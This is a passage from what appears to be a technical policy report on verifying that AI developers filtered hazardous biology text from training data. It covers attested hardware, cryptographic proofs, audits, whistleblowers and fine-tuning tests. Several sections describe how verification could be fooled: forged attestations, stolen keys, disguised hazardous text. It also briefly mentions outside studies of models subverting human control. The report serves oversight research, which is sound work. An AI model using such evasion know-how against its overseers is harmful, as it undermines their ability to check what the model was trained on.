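The traffic record also misses data that move between chips inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think all of these gaps can be closed with extensions that leave the basic design intact. They may be right, but the reinforcement learning gap is serious for filtering. On the rough figures given earlier, a proof that stops at the end of pretraining removes less than half as much risk as one that continues until the model is released.

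*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* is less specific about timing. Its roadmap puts training methods that commit first and prove later in the medium term, and network devices that fingerprint data in transit in the long term, without giving years for either. The proposal needs the training methods, and something close to the network devices, within three years.

A demonstration on a modest dense model by 2029 seems possible if several teams get funding soon. A proof that covers a frontier model from raw corpus to release probably won't exist before the early 2030s, and it could take much longer, because developers will keep changing how they train while the researchers work. The industry is moving towards number formats with 8 or even 4 bits, whereas the proposal is built around 16- and 32-bit arithmetic. At present, someone also has to design part of the proof system by hand for each type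 of chip. A switch to training in whole numbers could help, because matrix multiplication would be much faster to check, but no frontier developer currently pretrains entirely that way.

Several signs would show the 2029 date slipping. The clearest would be having no proof of backpropagation for a million-parameter transformer by the end of 2027, since such a model is about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and much of the remaining work depends on the result. Another would be a measured proving speed far below a million constraints per second, which would especially affect filtering. At a tenth of that speed, the 500 to 1,000 challenges would cost $70–140 million, about as much as the training run. A third would be an overhead that stays above 10% when someone tests repeatable training on thousands of chips. If nobody has a detailed design for mixture-of-experts models by 2028, the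 first working system may suit few of the models that regulators care about.

A proof that a hazard classifier ran on a random sample of a committed corpus needs none of these advances. On the estimates above, it would take a few thousand dollars of computing and some months of skilled work. If nobody has published one by the end of 2027, the reason will more likely be lack of interest or funding than difficult cryptography.

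## Could attested hardware give similar assurance sooner?

Chips that can sign statements about the code they run are already on sale. Their security features typically slow AI work by 1% to 27%, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes hundreds or thousands of times as much work as the original computation. Attested hardware could probably support a claim about the filtering step within months. A whole frontier training run is harder to cover, and in both cases the verifier has to trust the company that made the chips.

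### An attested filter run, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that shields its code and data from others with access to the machine, including the operator. Cloud companies rent out machines with TEEs so that customers can process confidential data, a practice the industry calls confidential computing. For attestation, the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signatures.

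Take the four documents from the hash-tree example, one of which was a paper on making a virus more transmissible. An attested filter run could go like this:

1. *Approve the code.* The verifier reads the filtering program and records its hash. The classifier can stay secret if the developer loads it as encrypted data and the program reports its hash.
2. *Measure the code.* The developer starts the program inside a TEE. The chip hashes the code and settings it has loaded, and engineers call this hash a measurement.
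3. *Load the documents.* The four documents enter in encrypted form. The program decrypts them and builds a hash tree, whose root is the fingerprint of the raw corpus.
4. *Filter.* The program runs the classifier on every document, drops the virus paper and builds a second tree over the other three.
5. *Sign.* The chip signs a short statement that contains the measurement, both roots, the classifier's hash and a random number the verifier has just supplied.

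The verifier then checks that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, that the measurement matches the approved code, and that the random number is the new one, which stops the developer from reusing an old statement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes these three checks for a system that scores grant applications. The checks take almost no computing, and the verifier never sees a document.

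Bicakci's design also strips hidden text from each application before scoring it, and records separate hashes of the original and cleaned files. A filter needs a similar precaution, because if the developer extracted the text from web pages after filtering, the model could learn from text that the classifier never checked. The second root should therefore cover the exact text used in training.

A run like this covers the first three of the five links: committing to the raw corpus, running the classifier on every document and removing what it flagged. It doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the result, so a developer could filter a corpus under attestation, file the signed statement and train on different data.

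To cover the other two links, the developer would also have to run the training program in TEEs. That program would start from fresh random weights, check every batch against the second root and sign a statement linking the root to a hash of the final weights. Like a proof, the signed statements would not show whether the classifier works well.

### Attestable Audits

The nearest working system tests finished models instead of filtering data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, wanted to solve a problem between developers, who don't want to hand over their weights, and auditors, who don't want to hand over test questions that a developer could train on. Their protocol has three stages:

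- *Preparation.* If the model is too big for the TEE, a program inside one compresses it and signs a statement linking the original to the smaller version.
- *Audit.* The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The program runs the test, and a public log records a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
- *Use.* A customer sends a question to the model inside a TEE and gets back an answer, with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

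The audit stage would need little change for filtering. It would run a classifier over a corpus instead of a model on a test. The last stage ties each answer to particular weights, so it would help with models that customers can reach only through a developer's servers.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without AI chips. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

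| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No TEE, one AI chip | 202 | $0.12 |

The protection slowed the model by only 10%. Running the model in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same four cores without protection, mainly because the TEE needs a larger machine. Based on the figures in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as an AI chip. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for the unprotected processor. Nearly all of the 48-fold difference comes from running a language model on a processor poorly suited to it. The researchers expected a version on AI chips with TEEs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and the overhead measured later on such chips is far lower.

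### How many chips can attestation cover?

In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Attestation of AI workloads got the third rating, "requires R&D". According to Ansari, the main limitation was that confidential computing on AI chips did not support work split across several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Schnabl and colleagues had identified the same limitation a year earlier.

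Nvidia's Blackwell chips have removed it within a single server. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes a Blackwell server that can protect groups of one, two, four or eight chips. Yin and Wang ran work on groups of two, started groups of four without testing them under load, and could not test eight because of a software fault. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on all eight chips of a similar server.

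Communication between servers remains the limit. Normally an AI chip can pass data straight to the network. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel encrypted through the main processor at both ends. Yin and Wang measured about 11 gigabytes a second from processor to chip, compared with 55 without protection. Neither team measured traffic between servers, but it could plausibly slow down by a similar factor, which would matter a great deal for a run on thousands of servers. A new standard called TDISP would let network cards and AI chips exchange data inside the protected area, but the hardware and software Asad and Grunseid used did not yet support it.

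Attestation also leaves out some of the software that connects the chips. A program on the host machine decides how the switches route data between chips, and Yin and Wang point out that a customer can't verify which version is running or what routes it has set. Customers usually accept this because the host is a cloud company with little reason to attack them. But when a developer trains on its own machines, the host is the party whose claim the verifier wants to check.

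Ansari's rating therefore still seems right for frontier training but too pessimistic for filtering. A filter classifier fits on one chip and reads each document separately, so a developer can split the corpus among many chips that don't need to communicate. Ansari considers TEEs suited to bounded tasks on single chips.

Support for larger clusters will probably improve without much help from governance funders, because AI companies want to protect their weights from theft. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. Fewer organizations have their own reasons to pay for a filtering program that outsiders can inspect, or for tools to check its statements.

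### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same machine with protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed. Training lost more, as the table shows.

| Model trained on eight chips | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
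| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The calculations ran as fast as before. The delay comes from encrypting the data that the chips exchange, which takes a larger share of the time when the calculations are faster. This explains the higher figure for 8-bit arithmetic. It is also a drawback for attested training, since developers are moving towards formats with fewer bits.

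Yin and Wang found that a language model serving users lost 13–27% of its speed in confidential mode. Software accounts for most of the gap between this and the 1–3% figure. Standard programs rely on overlapping many small transfers between processor and chip, but in confidential mode those transfers have to queue. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting, and Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30–40% before they fixed their software. Both teams work for firms in the confidential computing business, so an independent measurement would be useful. Yin and Wang also caution that most of their headline figures come from single runs.

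A filter should be near the bottom of this range, because it runs on single chips and can process documents in large batches. The filter in Deep Ignorance took about 2,900 chip-hours, or $12,000 at $4 an hour. A 3% slowdown would add around $350. Even a badly configured system that lost 40% of its speed would take about 1.67 times as long, adding about $8,000. By the earlier estimate, a zero-knowledge proof of the classifier's whole run would cost $1.6 million.

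The cost gap widens with the size of the corpus. For ten trillion tokens, filtering would cost roughly $200,000, and a 3% slowdown from attested hardware would add $6,000. If the cost of proving rises in proportion to the data, proving every classifier run would cost about $29 million. Proving only a random sample of the scores would be much cheaper, but the attested program processes the whole corpus.

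For training, attestation loses most of its price advantage. A 10–13% slowdown on a $100 million run costs $10–13 million, compared with an estimated $2–10 million for sampled proofs. The attestation figure is better supported because someone has trained models this way, though only on eight chips. Either cost could be much higher on a full cluster.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

A signed statement can be trusted only if the key used to sign it has stayed secret. Ansari reports that trust in Nvidia's system starts from keys fused into each chip at the factory. A manufacturer that kept copies could sign a valid statement about a filter run that never happened, and so could a government that forced the manufacturer to cooperate.

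Few manufacturers make the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that the supply chain depends heavily on TSMC to make chips, Nvidia to design them and ASML to supply manufacturing equipment. Most of these companies are in the United States or allied countries. An American regulator could reasonably accept Nvidia's signature from an American developer. The Chinese government probably wouldn't accept it as evidence that the United States was keeping a treaty, and the US government would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise this as one of their two main objections to relying on hardware.

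Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. Filtering takes little enough compute to repeat two or three times, but the developer's corpus would be exposed if any one of the systems were insecure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a related method without protected hardware, in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. This works if at least one provider is honest, but the providers would presumably have to see the data.

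TEEs can also fail when the manufacturer is honest. Ansari lists repeated vulnerabilities in SGX, an older Intel system. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on how protected processors handle memory, and academic teams published further physical attacks on such processors later that year. A verifier can refuse statements from flawed versions, but only after someone has made the flaw public.

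Confidential computing mainly protects a customer from the company that runs the data centre. Physical attacks are a particular problem here because a developer that filters its data on its own premises has unlimited physical access to the chips. A single stolen key might be enough to forge attestations for years.

The developer could instead run the filter in a room that both parties guard, or in the data centre of a cloud company that neither controls. The filter in Deep Ignorance needed only ten servers, with 80 chips in total, and ran for about a day and a half. Filtering ten trillion tokens would take the same servers about four weeks. A training cluster with tens of thousands of chips is much harder to guard, so the physical weakness of TEEs matters less for filtering than for training.

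Ansari argues that hardware for governance should make tampering evident, as the seals and cameras of nuclear inspectors do, but doesn't need to be tamper-proof. This is a sensible standard for a regulator that can punish a company afterwards, but it may be less reassuring to a state that fears its rival will gain a decisive lead before anyone notices the tampering. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came from a 2024 workshop with hardware-security researchers, list protection against attackers with the resources of a state as an open challenge.

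### Hardware built for verification

Some researchers want to design chips for this purpose from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes FlexHEG, a system that would put each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt, sign and record them. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule.

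The guarantee processor would ideally have an open-source design, so that rival governments could examine it for back doors. They would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design, perhaps by taking apart randomly chosen finished devices. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys or permanently disable itself.

To check a filtering claim, the guarantee processor could hash the training data as they reach the chip and compare the hashes with the retained corpus. It could also account for all the computation the chip does, which would help to rule out hidden training on other data. Ansari describes both abilities, but warns that nobody has worked out how much sending all the chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down. The FlexHEG researchers, whom Ansari quotes, are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically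 feasible" but expect early versions to compromise on security.

External monitoring devices are less ambitious because they work with existing AI chips. The sampled-proof proposal relies on one such device, an auditor-owned tap that records traffic between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also propose an interim version that uses network cards already in the cluster to sign a record of the traffic they carry. These cards are easier to introduce but give weaker protection against tampering with their software or supply chain.

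A monitor might be more useful for verifying filtering if the auditor placed it between the storage system and the training cluster. It would hash every document on its way in and compare the hashes with the fingerprint from the attested filter run. It wouldn't need to follow the training computation, which avoids most of the difficulties with rounding and with matching network traffic. People would have to inspect the machines to make sure data had no other way in, such as a disk hidden inside a server. The developer could also bring in text disguised as something else, such as part of a software update. The monitor alone would not show that the released weights came from this cluster.

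### Is verification-grade silicon six to ten years away?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take three years, compared with six to ten years for custom chips good enough for verification. The chip estimate covers everything from specification to certification and installation across whole clusters, and they give no source for it.

Hardware researchers give somewhat shorter estimates. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. That totals five and a half to eight years, so the two groups mostly agree on when deployment would be widespread.

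They differ more on when the first usable hardware could appear. On Aarne and colleagues' figures, a project that started now could have chips between spring 2028 and late 2030. A developer could use such chips before they are widespread by fitting out one cluster and training its next model there. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists deployment by 2027 among its design goals, so that the devices could go into the large data centres then being planned. That target now looks out of reach for the full design. The FlexHEG researchers thought that high standards of physical security could take several years.

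Comparing three years with six to ten is also unfair to hardware, because the first figure is for a cryptographic proof of concept and the second is for full deployment of hardware. If both methods must cover a frontier run, they could plausibly be ready at about the same time, in the early 2030s.

The estimate for custom chips also doesn't apply to the TEEs that Nvidia and others already sell. These fall short of what a treaty between rivals would need, but they are good enough to start attesting filter runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also suggest using TEEs on the AI chips to cover traffic within a server, which their network taps can't capture.

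### Combining attestation and proofs

A developer can train on ordinary chips and use protected ones only for checking. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system of this kind for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one training record. A TEE repeats randomly chosen training steps to see whether it gets the same result as the ordinary chip. The checks run in the background, so training doesn't have to stop for them.

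If the TEE repeated 5% of training steps, a developer that slipped undeclared documents into 90 steps would have about a 1% chance (0.95^90) of escaping detection. If the developer put all the documents into one step instead, the chance would be 95%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16 million tokens per step, which is enough for over a thousand virology papers. A model would probably learn much less from seeing the documents in a single step than from repeated exposure, but it's unclear how much less.

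*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines random replay with a chain of fingerprints. At every training step, the system multiplies the model's weights by a fixed matrix, hashes the much smaller result and adds that hash to a signed record along with hashes of the training data. A cheater could make changes that this fingerprint misses, but only by altering many weights at once, which makes the change easier to catch when the system replays a step. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and needed 11% more memory.

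A verifier can use the record to check whether a particular document went into training, but only if the text matches exactly. The verifier also has to trust the program that signs the record, and that program runs on the developer's own machine. In the strict version of the design, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the program ran correctly. In the faster version, Liu and Sharma hide the program's keys in scrambled code and assume that the developer can't extract them. A TEE is a stronger basis for trust than scrambled code and could presumably replace it.

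The most practical combination for filtering is probably an attested run backed by a small proof. The attested program would read the whole corpus, and the developer would then prove in zero knowledge that the classifier flags none of 46,000 random documents from the filtered corpus. On the earlier estimate, this would cost about $1,600 in computing. Even if the developer forged the chip's signature, the proof would have a 99% chance of exposing them if they had left in more than one flagged document in every 10,000.

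The table compares the options. The costs are extra costs on top of the filtering or training itself.

| Method | Cost | Readiness | What the verifier must trust | Adversary it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested filter run | About 3%, or $350 for 550 billion tokens | Could start now | Chip maker, filtering code | A company that can't tamper with the machines in private |
| Attested training run | 11–24% on eight chips, unknown on a cluster | Needs fast protected links between servers | Chip maker, training code, software that controls the switches | A company that can't tamper with the machines in private |
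| FlexHEG | Unknown | First chips perhaps 2028–2030 | Open design, factory, enclosure | States, if the enclosure holds |
| Proof of the whole filter run | $1.6 million for 550 billion tokens | Possible soon, but nobody has built it | Cryptography, proving software | States |
| Sampled proof of training | 2–10%, or 9–24% for claims about data (estimates) | Demonstration by 2029 at best | Cryptography, proving software, network tap | States, except for small additions of data |
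| Attested filter run plus sampled proof | About $2,000 for 550 billion tokens | Some months of work | For large collections, either the chip maker or the cryptography | Anyone who can defeat only one of the two |

Proofs have a clear advantage only in the last two columns, and it is smaller in practice than in theory. Proving software can have bugs, like the one that let a version of zkLLM accept altered weights, and the sampled proof of training needs a physical device that someone has to guard. But a verifier can fix faulty software and ask for a new proof if the developer has kept its data. If a manufacturer's keys leak, every statement signed with them becomes doubtful, including those about models released years earlier.

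## What could audits and capability tests establish without new cryptography?

Proofs and attested chips let a developer support a claim without showing anyone its data. If the developer lets a trusted outsider see the data, that person can check the same claim with ordinary tools and judge whether the filter worked well, which a proof can't show. Outsiders can also test the finished model without seeing the data.

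### What an auditor with access could do

An auditor would probably begin by reading the filter's code and settings, which might take a few days and could reveal gaps that would remain even with a valid proof. For example, if a developer copied the two-stage filter from Deep Ignorance with an English blocklist, a virology paper in Russian could enter the retained corpus without reaching the classifier.

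The auditor could then draw random documents from the retained corpus and run the classifier on them. If it flagged none of 46,000 documents, the auditor could be 99% confident that it would flag fewer than one in 10,000 of the corpus, as with sampled proofs. At the speed of the Deep Ignorance filter, this would take about three chip-hours and cost around $10, compared with $1,600 for proving the same scores.

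Reviewing random documents reveals little about whether the classifier is right, because hazardous text is so rare. A virologist would learn more from documents that the blocklist caught and the classifier cleared. If 300 of these, chosen at random, all turned out to be harmless, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the documents in this group are hazardous.

That is weaker than it sounds. At 1,000 tokens per document, the blocklist would catch about 46 million documents in a corpus the size of the one in Deep Ignorance. If the classifier cleared half of them, 1% of the cleared documents would still be 230,000. The virologist should therefore focus on documents that scored just below the threshold, where mistakes are probably most common.

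The auditor could also repeat the whole filter run and compare the result with the retained corpus. A few borderline documents might be classified differently because chips round their results, but a skipped batch would be obvious.

### What it costs to repeat the filter run

O'Brien and colleagues used 2,880 chip-hours to filter 550 billion tokens. Repeating that would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour, or $11,500 at the $4 rate used in the earlier estimates.

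A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly what a model like Llama 3.1 405B needs, is 27 times as large. Repeating the filter run would take about 78,500 chip-hours and cost $157,000 at the lower rate or $314,000 at the higher one. A thousand chips could finish in a little over three days. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The computing time grows in proportion to the number of tokens.
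- The blocklist again sends only 8.4% of documents to the classifier. If the classifier had to read everything, the cost at $2 an hour could rise to about $1.9 million.
- The classifier is as small as the one in Deep Ignorance. One with ten times as many parameters would need roughly ten times as much computing.
- The raw corpus is still available on fast storage near the chips.

The original run also seems to have used its chips inefficiently. By O'Brien and colleagues' figures, the classifier needed about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, which 80 H100 chips at full speed could do in under an hour. The blocklist search runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have sat idle for much of the time. A better-organised repeat could plausibly cost several times less.

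To test only whether some batches skipped the filter, an auditor can rerun it on a random sample rather than the whole corpus. If the developer divides the corpus into 10,000 batches and 1% of them skipped the filter, a random sample of 460 batches has a 99% chance of including at least one that did. Rerunning the filter on that sample would cost about $7,000.

### Repeating parts of the training run

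Repeating the filter run doesn't show that the developer trained on the result. To check this, the auditor can repeat parts of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, say 1,000 times, and records which documents it used between one save and the next.
2. Afterwards, the auditor picks some of these intervals at random.
3. A separate group of chips loads the weights from the start of an interval and trains on the recorded documents.
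4. The auditor compares the new weights with the ones the developer saved at the end of the interval, and checks that the documents came from the retained corpus.

Finding a place to do this is difficult because the weights, code and data all have to go there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a data centre that all parties trust not to leak anything, but call this "a tall order" when the parties are rival states. A company and a regulator could probably settle for a guarded room at the company's own site.

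Repeating ten intervals that together make up 1% of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million. If the full run took 10 million chip-hours, a thousand chips could repeat those intervals in about four days.

Ten checks would have about a 65% chance of catching a developer that added hazardous documents in 100 of the 1,000 intervals, but only a 10% chance if it added them in ten. To have a 99% chance of catching it, the auditor would have to repeat about 4% of the run in the first case and 37% in the second.

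Unless the developer made its training exactly repeatable, the auditor would also have to accept new weights that only nearly matched the saved ones, so a little extra training could go undetected.

The developer could also cheat without causing a mismatch by disguising hazardous text, perhaps by encoding it as something that looks like program data, and including it in the corpus it shows the auditor. The repeated training would match because these were the real inputs. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved problem in AI verification. A cryptographic proof would have the same weakness, since the classifier would pass the disguised text. A person who reads samples of the corpus at least has some chance of noticing that part of it makes no sense.

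### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff know things that aren't in the files, such as why someone lowered a threshold or which data arrived too late to be filtered. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes simpler and better precedented than the technical methods. They mainly doubt how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

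Whistleblowers are probably less reliable for filtering than for most things a treaty might cover, because a few engineers could leave a filter switched off, while hiding a data centre takes a lot of people. If each person who knows about a false claim has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 64% when 20 people know (1 − 0.95^20) and 14% when three know.

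Interviews are more promising for finding honest mistakes, since most employees have no reason to hide them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

### What an audit can't settle

The biggest gap is that auditors cannot confirm that the developer trained on the corpus it shows them. A developer that skipped the filter could run it after training and present the filtered corpus as its training data. The code would look right, and rerunning the filter would produce the same corpus.

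The easiest remedy is for the developer to commit to the retained corpus before training starts, which takes only an ordinary hash. An auditor could then rerun randomly chosen intervals of training to check that the weights came from that corpus, though this could miss small additions to the data. An auditor who arrives a year after training, when the developer may have deleted the raw data, can do much less.

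The other problem is secrecy, because an auditor who has seen one company's data and methods could later work for a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion at Anthropic and OpenAI: having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A source told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Training data is one example.

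The removed documents need particular care, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release even their fairly harmless ones. An auditor could reasonably read such documents on the developer's premises without taking copies.

These precautions may be enough between a company and its regulator, but they are much less likely to satisfy two states competing to build the best models, because an inspector who sees a useful training method can't forget it.

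### Audit duties and pledges in late 2026

Illinois has the strictest AI audit law in the United States. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

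The Illinois audit may never cover training data. The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the signing, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include securing the weights and deciding when to deploy a model, but not training data. If a developer named filtering among its safeguards, the auditor would have to check it and could demand any materials reasonably needed to do so. But a developer could avoid this by leaving filtering out of the framework.

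The law also covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and only if their developers have over $500 million in annual revenue. Llama 3.1 405B took less than half that many operations, so the law would not cover even a model of that size. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, and many of them are smaller still.

Two other parts of the law could help. From 2027 it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation. A lie about removing weapons-related text would plausibly count, though the version of the bill before signing exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects whistleblowers, but the same version defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for the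 risk of serious safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who runs a data pipeline.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. That objection is fair for audits of a whole safety framework but weak for audits of a filter run, because the auditor can repeat the run.

California has regulated AI auditors but has not required anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that from January 2029, anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law must register with the state. A September 2026 executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

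The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering filtering, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of, among other things, how they cleaned and filtered their training data. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The documentation is useful, but it doesn't show that a developer ran the filter it describes. The European Commission can request the documentation and can also evaluate a model itself. But Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the EU's rules with those of California and New York, which mostly make developers assess and disclose their own practices.

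The voluntary pledges give outsiders more access than the laws do. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes evaluators of frontier models need access to how the models were trained. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions. METR could therefore probably investigate Anthropic's data filtering, but it hasn't announced plans to do so.

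Expertise may be a bigger obstacle. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is better placed to judge a virology filter, but Infobae reports that it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered them access to "training and evaluation data", among other things, depending on what each assessment needs. But the assessments cover subjects other than data filtering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert human control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the other two assessors will study the company's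 alignment tests and the internal workings of its models.

The terms would also make it hard to investigate a suspicious claim. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved, and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

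None of these laws or pledges currently requires an outsider to check a hazard filter. Changing that would mostly mean adding a few lines to a contract or to a state's guidance to auditors, which would cost far less than a research programme on proofs.

### Testing the finished model

A capability evaluation needs no access to the training data. The simplest kind is a knowledge test such as WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover six areas, including dual-use virology, ways to edit viral genomes and the history of bioweapons. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside assessments of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. OpenAI also gave outside testers early versions of the model and versions with fewer safeguards, which makes it harder to mistake a refusal for a lack of capability.

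These tests are often rushed. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that SecureBio had eight days to test two versions of GPT-5.5. Two other groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A fine-tuning test is more demanding. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on hazardous or proxy text, tests its knowledge at regular intervals and records how much training it needs to reach a set score. Ideally the evaluator does the same to an unfiltered model of the same design, to see how much of the delay is due to filtering. Few developers would train an unfiltered version of a frontier model just for this test, so the evaluator would usually have to make the comparison on smaller models.

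Each of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, that is about $140, somewhat more than the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimated. If the time grows in proportion to model size, the same test on a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 2,000 chip-hours and cost $8,000. Sixty-four chips could run it in a day and a half, which is short enough for even a one-week testing period. The main costs would be the dataset and staff.

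Fine-tuning also provides evidence about how the developer made the model safe. If a supposedly filtered model quickly regained dangerous knowledge after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as the models with only circuit breaking did in Deep Ignorance, an evaluator would have good reason to doubt the developer's claim. Slow recovery would be weaker evidence that the developer filtered the data, because active suppression during pretraining can also slow relearning.

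### Does testing the model make proof of its data unnecessary?

A regulator worried about biological weapons cares about what a model can do, and filtering is only a way to limit that. Even a perfect proof of filtering wouldn't reassure the regulator if the model could still help someone make a weapon. If the model can't help even after serious attempts to restore its knowledge, it hardly matters which documents the developer removed.

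Testing also detects a filter that runs as designed but filters poorly. Only a test of the resulting model showed that Anthropic's combination of two classifiers had failed on real data.

The table compares an audit with tests of the finished model on the seven ways that filtering can fail.

| Failure | Audit with access to the data | Tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not filter | Yes, if it has to allow an audit | Yes, if the knowledge shows up |
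| The developer removes the wrong subject matter | Probably, if the auditors know the subject | Yes, if the tests cover the right subject |
| The classifier misses hazardous documents | Often, from well-chosen samples | Yes, if the model learned enough from them |
| Hazardous material enters in later training | Yes, if the audit covers those stages | Yes, if testers get the released version |
| A pipeline error lets documents through | Yes, by repeating the filter run | Only if the error was large |
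| The developer lies about having filtered | Only if the auditor can tie the corpus to the model | Only if the knowledge shows up |
| Someone restores the capability after release | No | Fine-tuning tests estimate how hard this is |

Of the 100 units of risk in the earlier breakdown, a perfect proof covering all training up to release would remove 25. The first six failures in the table account for 75, and a good enough test would expose the harmful cases of all of them. No real test is that good, and exposing a failure reduces risk only if someone then fixes the model or holds it back. But a mediocre test could still easily remove more than 25 units.

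One argument against relying on tests is that they can fail to bring out knowledge a model has. O'Brien and colleagues state that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case. A later attacker may find a better method, as Rosati and colleagues did when they changed the form of the weights. When that happens, the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it.

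Multiple-choice tests can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating what a model knows. When O'Brien and colleagues interfered directly with the filtered models' internal calculations, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when they had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for choosing between answers. An honest developer could therefore fail a badly designed test, though better questions would help prevent this. They would not help much when a dangerous model passes because nobody found the right prompt.

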